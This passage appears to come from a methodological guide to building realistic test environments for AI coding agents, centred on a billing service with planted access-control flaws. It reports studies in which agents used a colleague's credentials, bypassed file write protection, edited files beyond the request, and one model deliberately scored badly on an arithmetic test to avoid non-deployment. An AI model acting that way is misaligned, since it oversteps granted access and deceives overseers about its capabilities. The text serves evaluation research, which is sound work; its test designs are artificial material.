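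Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WitnessGym*, ran a comparison of about the necessary size. They matched 700 injected Java bugs with 700 historical ones by project and edit size, and had two models choose the more realistic code change in each pair. They showed each pair in both orders, because a model may favour the change it sees first. The models were right 51.6 and 52.1 percent of the time, and both 90 percent intervals fell between 45 and 55 percent.

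A careless judge would also score about 50 percent, so Qi and colleagues added obvious signs of tampering to 100 of the injected bugs. The judges then picked out 92 and 84.5 percent of them, which shows that they could detect obvious signs, though they might still have missed subtle ones. The billing test needs the same control.

The comparison also needs a baseline. Lim and Neo cut real coding sessions off partway and had a model continue them as tests. When each version was compared with other real sessions, the judge preferred the continued sessions 42 percent of the time and the originals 43 percent of the time, so the continuations lost little realism by this measure. The builder can get a baseline by putting a real flaw through the comparison in place of the planted one. If the judge also calls the real flaw planted 65 percent of the time, the planted flaw's score is weak evidence of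 its origin.

The supply of real flaws is limited. Liu and colleagues' 46 real flaws and Duarte and colleagues' 30 total at most 76, fewer than the 85 needed for even the easiest question in the table. Showing the same pair twice doesn't add an independent observation. The builder could plant several flaws and pair each with many real ones, but the analysis would have to account for flaws that appear in more than one pair, as Qi and colleagues' analysis did.

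The judge should see the finished endpoint with its siblings, as the agent will. Qi and colleagues showed their judges only the changed lines, but a missing check is visible only by comparison with code that has one. The builder should also remove project names so the judge can't recognise a published flaw. The method has a good precedent, but no one has tried this comparison on access-control flaws.

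### Planting several variants

One endpoint might happen to suit one agent, so the builder can plant the same flaw in other features, such as refund histories and account statements, and check whether the agents rank in the same order each time.

Qi and colleagues' results are encouraging for tests of skill. They rewrote the code around one type of bug with 1, 3, 5 or 10 structural changes, and asked six agents to write a test exposing the bug. When the agents knew which functions led to the bug, their ranking stayed the same at all four levels, apart from one tie. Without that information, the third and fourth agents swapped places at two levels, where the gaps between them were only 2 and 3 percentage points.

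Rankings of conduct may be less stable. Each of the three models in Lim and Neo's study had the highest rate of a different kind of overstepping. DeepSeek V4 Pro most often used a colleague's credentials, GPT-5.6 Terra most often bypassed a file's write protection, and Kimi K3 most often edited files when the user had only asked a question. The differences in the first two tests could be due to chance, since the models' rates ranged only from 1 to 6 percent and from 87 to 94 percent. Kimi's lead in the third, 31 percent against 15 for the next model, is less likely to be due to chance.

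Chance alone can also change how the agents rank. Suppose one agent submits the wrong fix in 30 percent of runs and another in 20 percent. With 50 runs each, they would swap places on a given variant about one time in ten. Across four variants, they would swap at least once in about a third of experiments, even if the variants were equally good. The builder should look at the size of the differences as well as the ranking.

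### Why the agent did it

An agent that submits the billing-role check may have known it was incomplete or may have trusted the old test. Gerson and Aditya, who built more than 20 environments for studying models' motives, recommend five principles for designing them. The behaviour should have several possible causes and not be easy to predict from a model's training. The user's wishes should be clear, nothing in the environment should nudge the model to misbehave, and the situation should be realistic. The first two principles matter mainly for research into motives, but the other three apply to any test of conduct.

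To make the intent clear, the billing service's ticket specifies that each company must be able to export only its own invoices. To avoid nudges, the sandbox contains no note suggesting that programmers look through customer files when an export fails. Gerson and Aditya warn against giving a model both a bad action and a reason for it, because the model may then just be following the suggestion.

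Unclear instructions can account for most of an alarming result. In one environment, DeepSeek R1 read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 percent on an arithmetic test, and it deliberately did badly in about 60 percent of runs. It seemed to have concluded that the user wanted this. Two sets of changes meant to clear up the confusion reduced the rate to 6.5 and 4.2 percent.

However, one set of changes included a comment telling models to ignore the passage about consequences, and that comment may have done more than clarify the user's wishes. The companion post, *why did my model do that*, calls such edits the most effective way to test an explanation, but warns that it can be hard to know what an edit has changed.

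The stale test raises the same difficulty. The builder could add a second company to it and see whether the agent still writes the wrong fix. But the new test would remind the agent that companies must be kept apart, as well as reject the wrong fix. If the agent then wrote a correct fix, the builder still wouldn't know whether it had earlier taken a shortcut or misunderstood the task. The agent's notes might help, for example if the agent wrote that the role check was incomplete but submitted it anyway.

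### Where realism gets in the way

An explicit rule makes an agent's conduct easier to judge, but it also changes the situation being tested. In Lim and Neo's test of write protection, the three models bypassed the protection in 87 to 94 percent of runs when no rule mentioned it. After the researchers added a project instruction against editing protected files or changing their permissions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing it, while Kimi K3 still did so in 13 percent of runs. Many of the bypasses without the rule may have been attempts to repair what looked like a broken setting.

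The builder should therefore run the billing test both with and without a rule against opening customers' files, and report the two results separately.

An agent in a realistic session may also never reach the planted flaw. In some of Lim and Neo's runs, the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's credentials, which partly explains the low rate of misuse. In the billing service, an agent might repair the endpoint without looking at the storage. A log entry pointing to the stored files would lead more agents to them, but it would also be a nudge. The builder can leave it out, record which agents saw that they had access, and accept that the test will need more runs.

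Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, measured this conflict directly. In their simulated tests, one model wrote several versions of each step, and the model under test criticised them and chose the most realistic. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised the realism win rate from 10 to 26 percent. But for all four models, the tests followed their intended scenarios less closely. The drop was largest for GPT-5.5, which mentioned the purpose of the test in only about 9 percent of its criticisms.

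The loss isn't inevitable, because realism also improved among the tests that followed their scenarios at least as closely as before. The builder can protect the billing test by finalizing the three planted flaws and their checks first, then improving only the material around them. After every change, the builder should repeat the checks on the running service, since even tidying the setup script could accidentally tighten the storage policy and remove a flaw.
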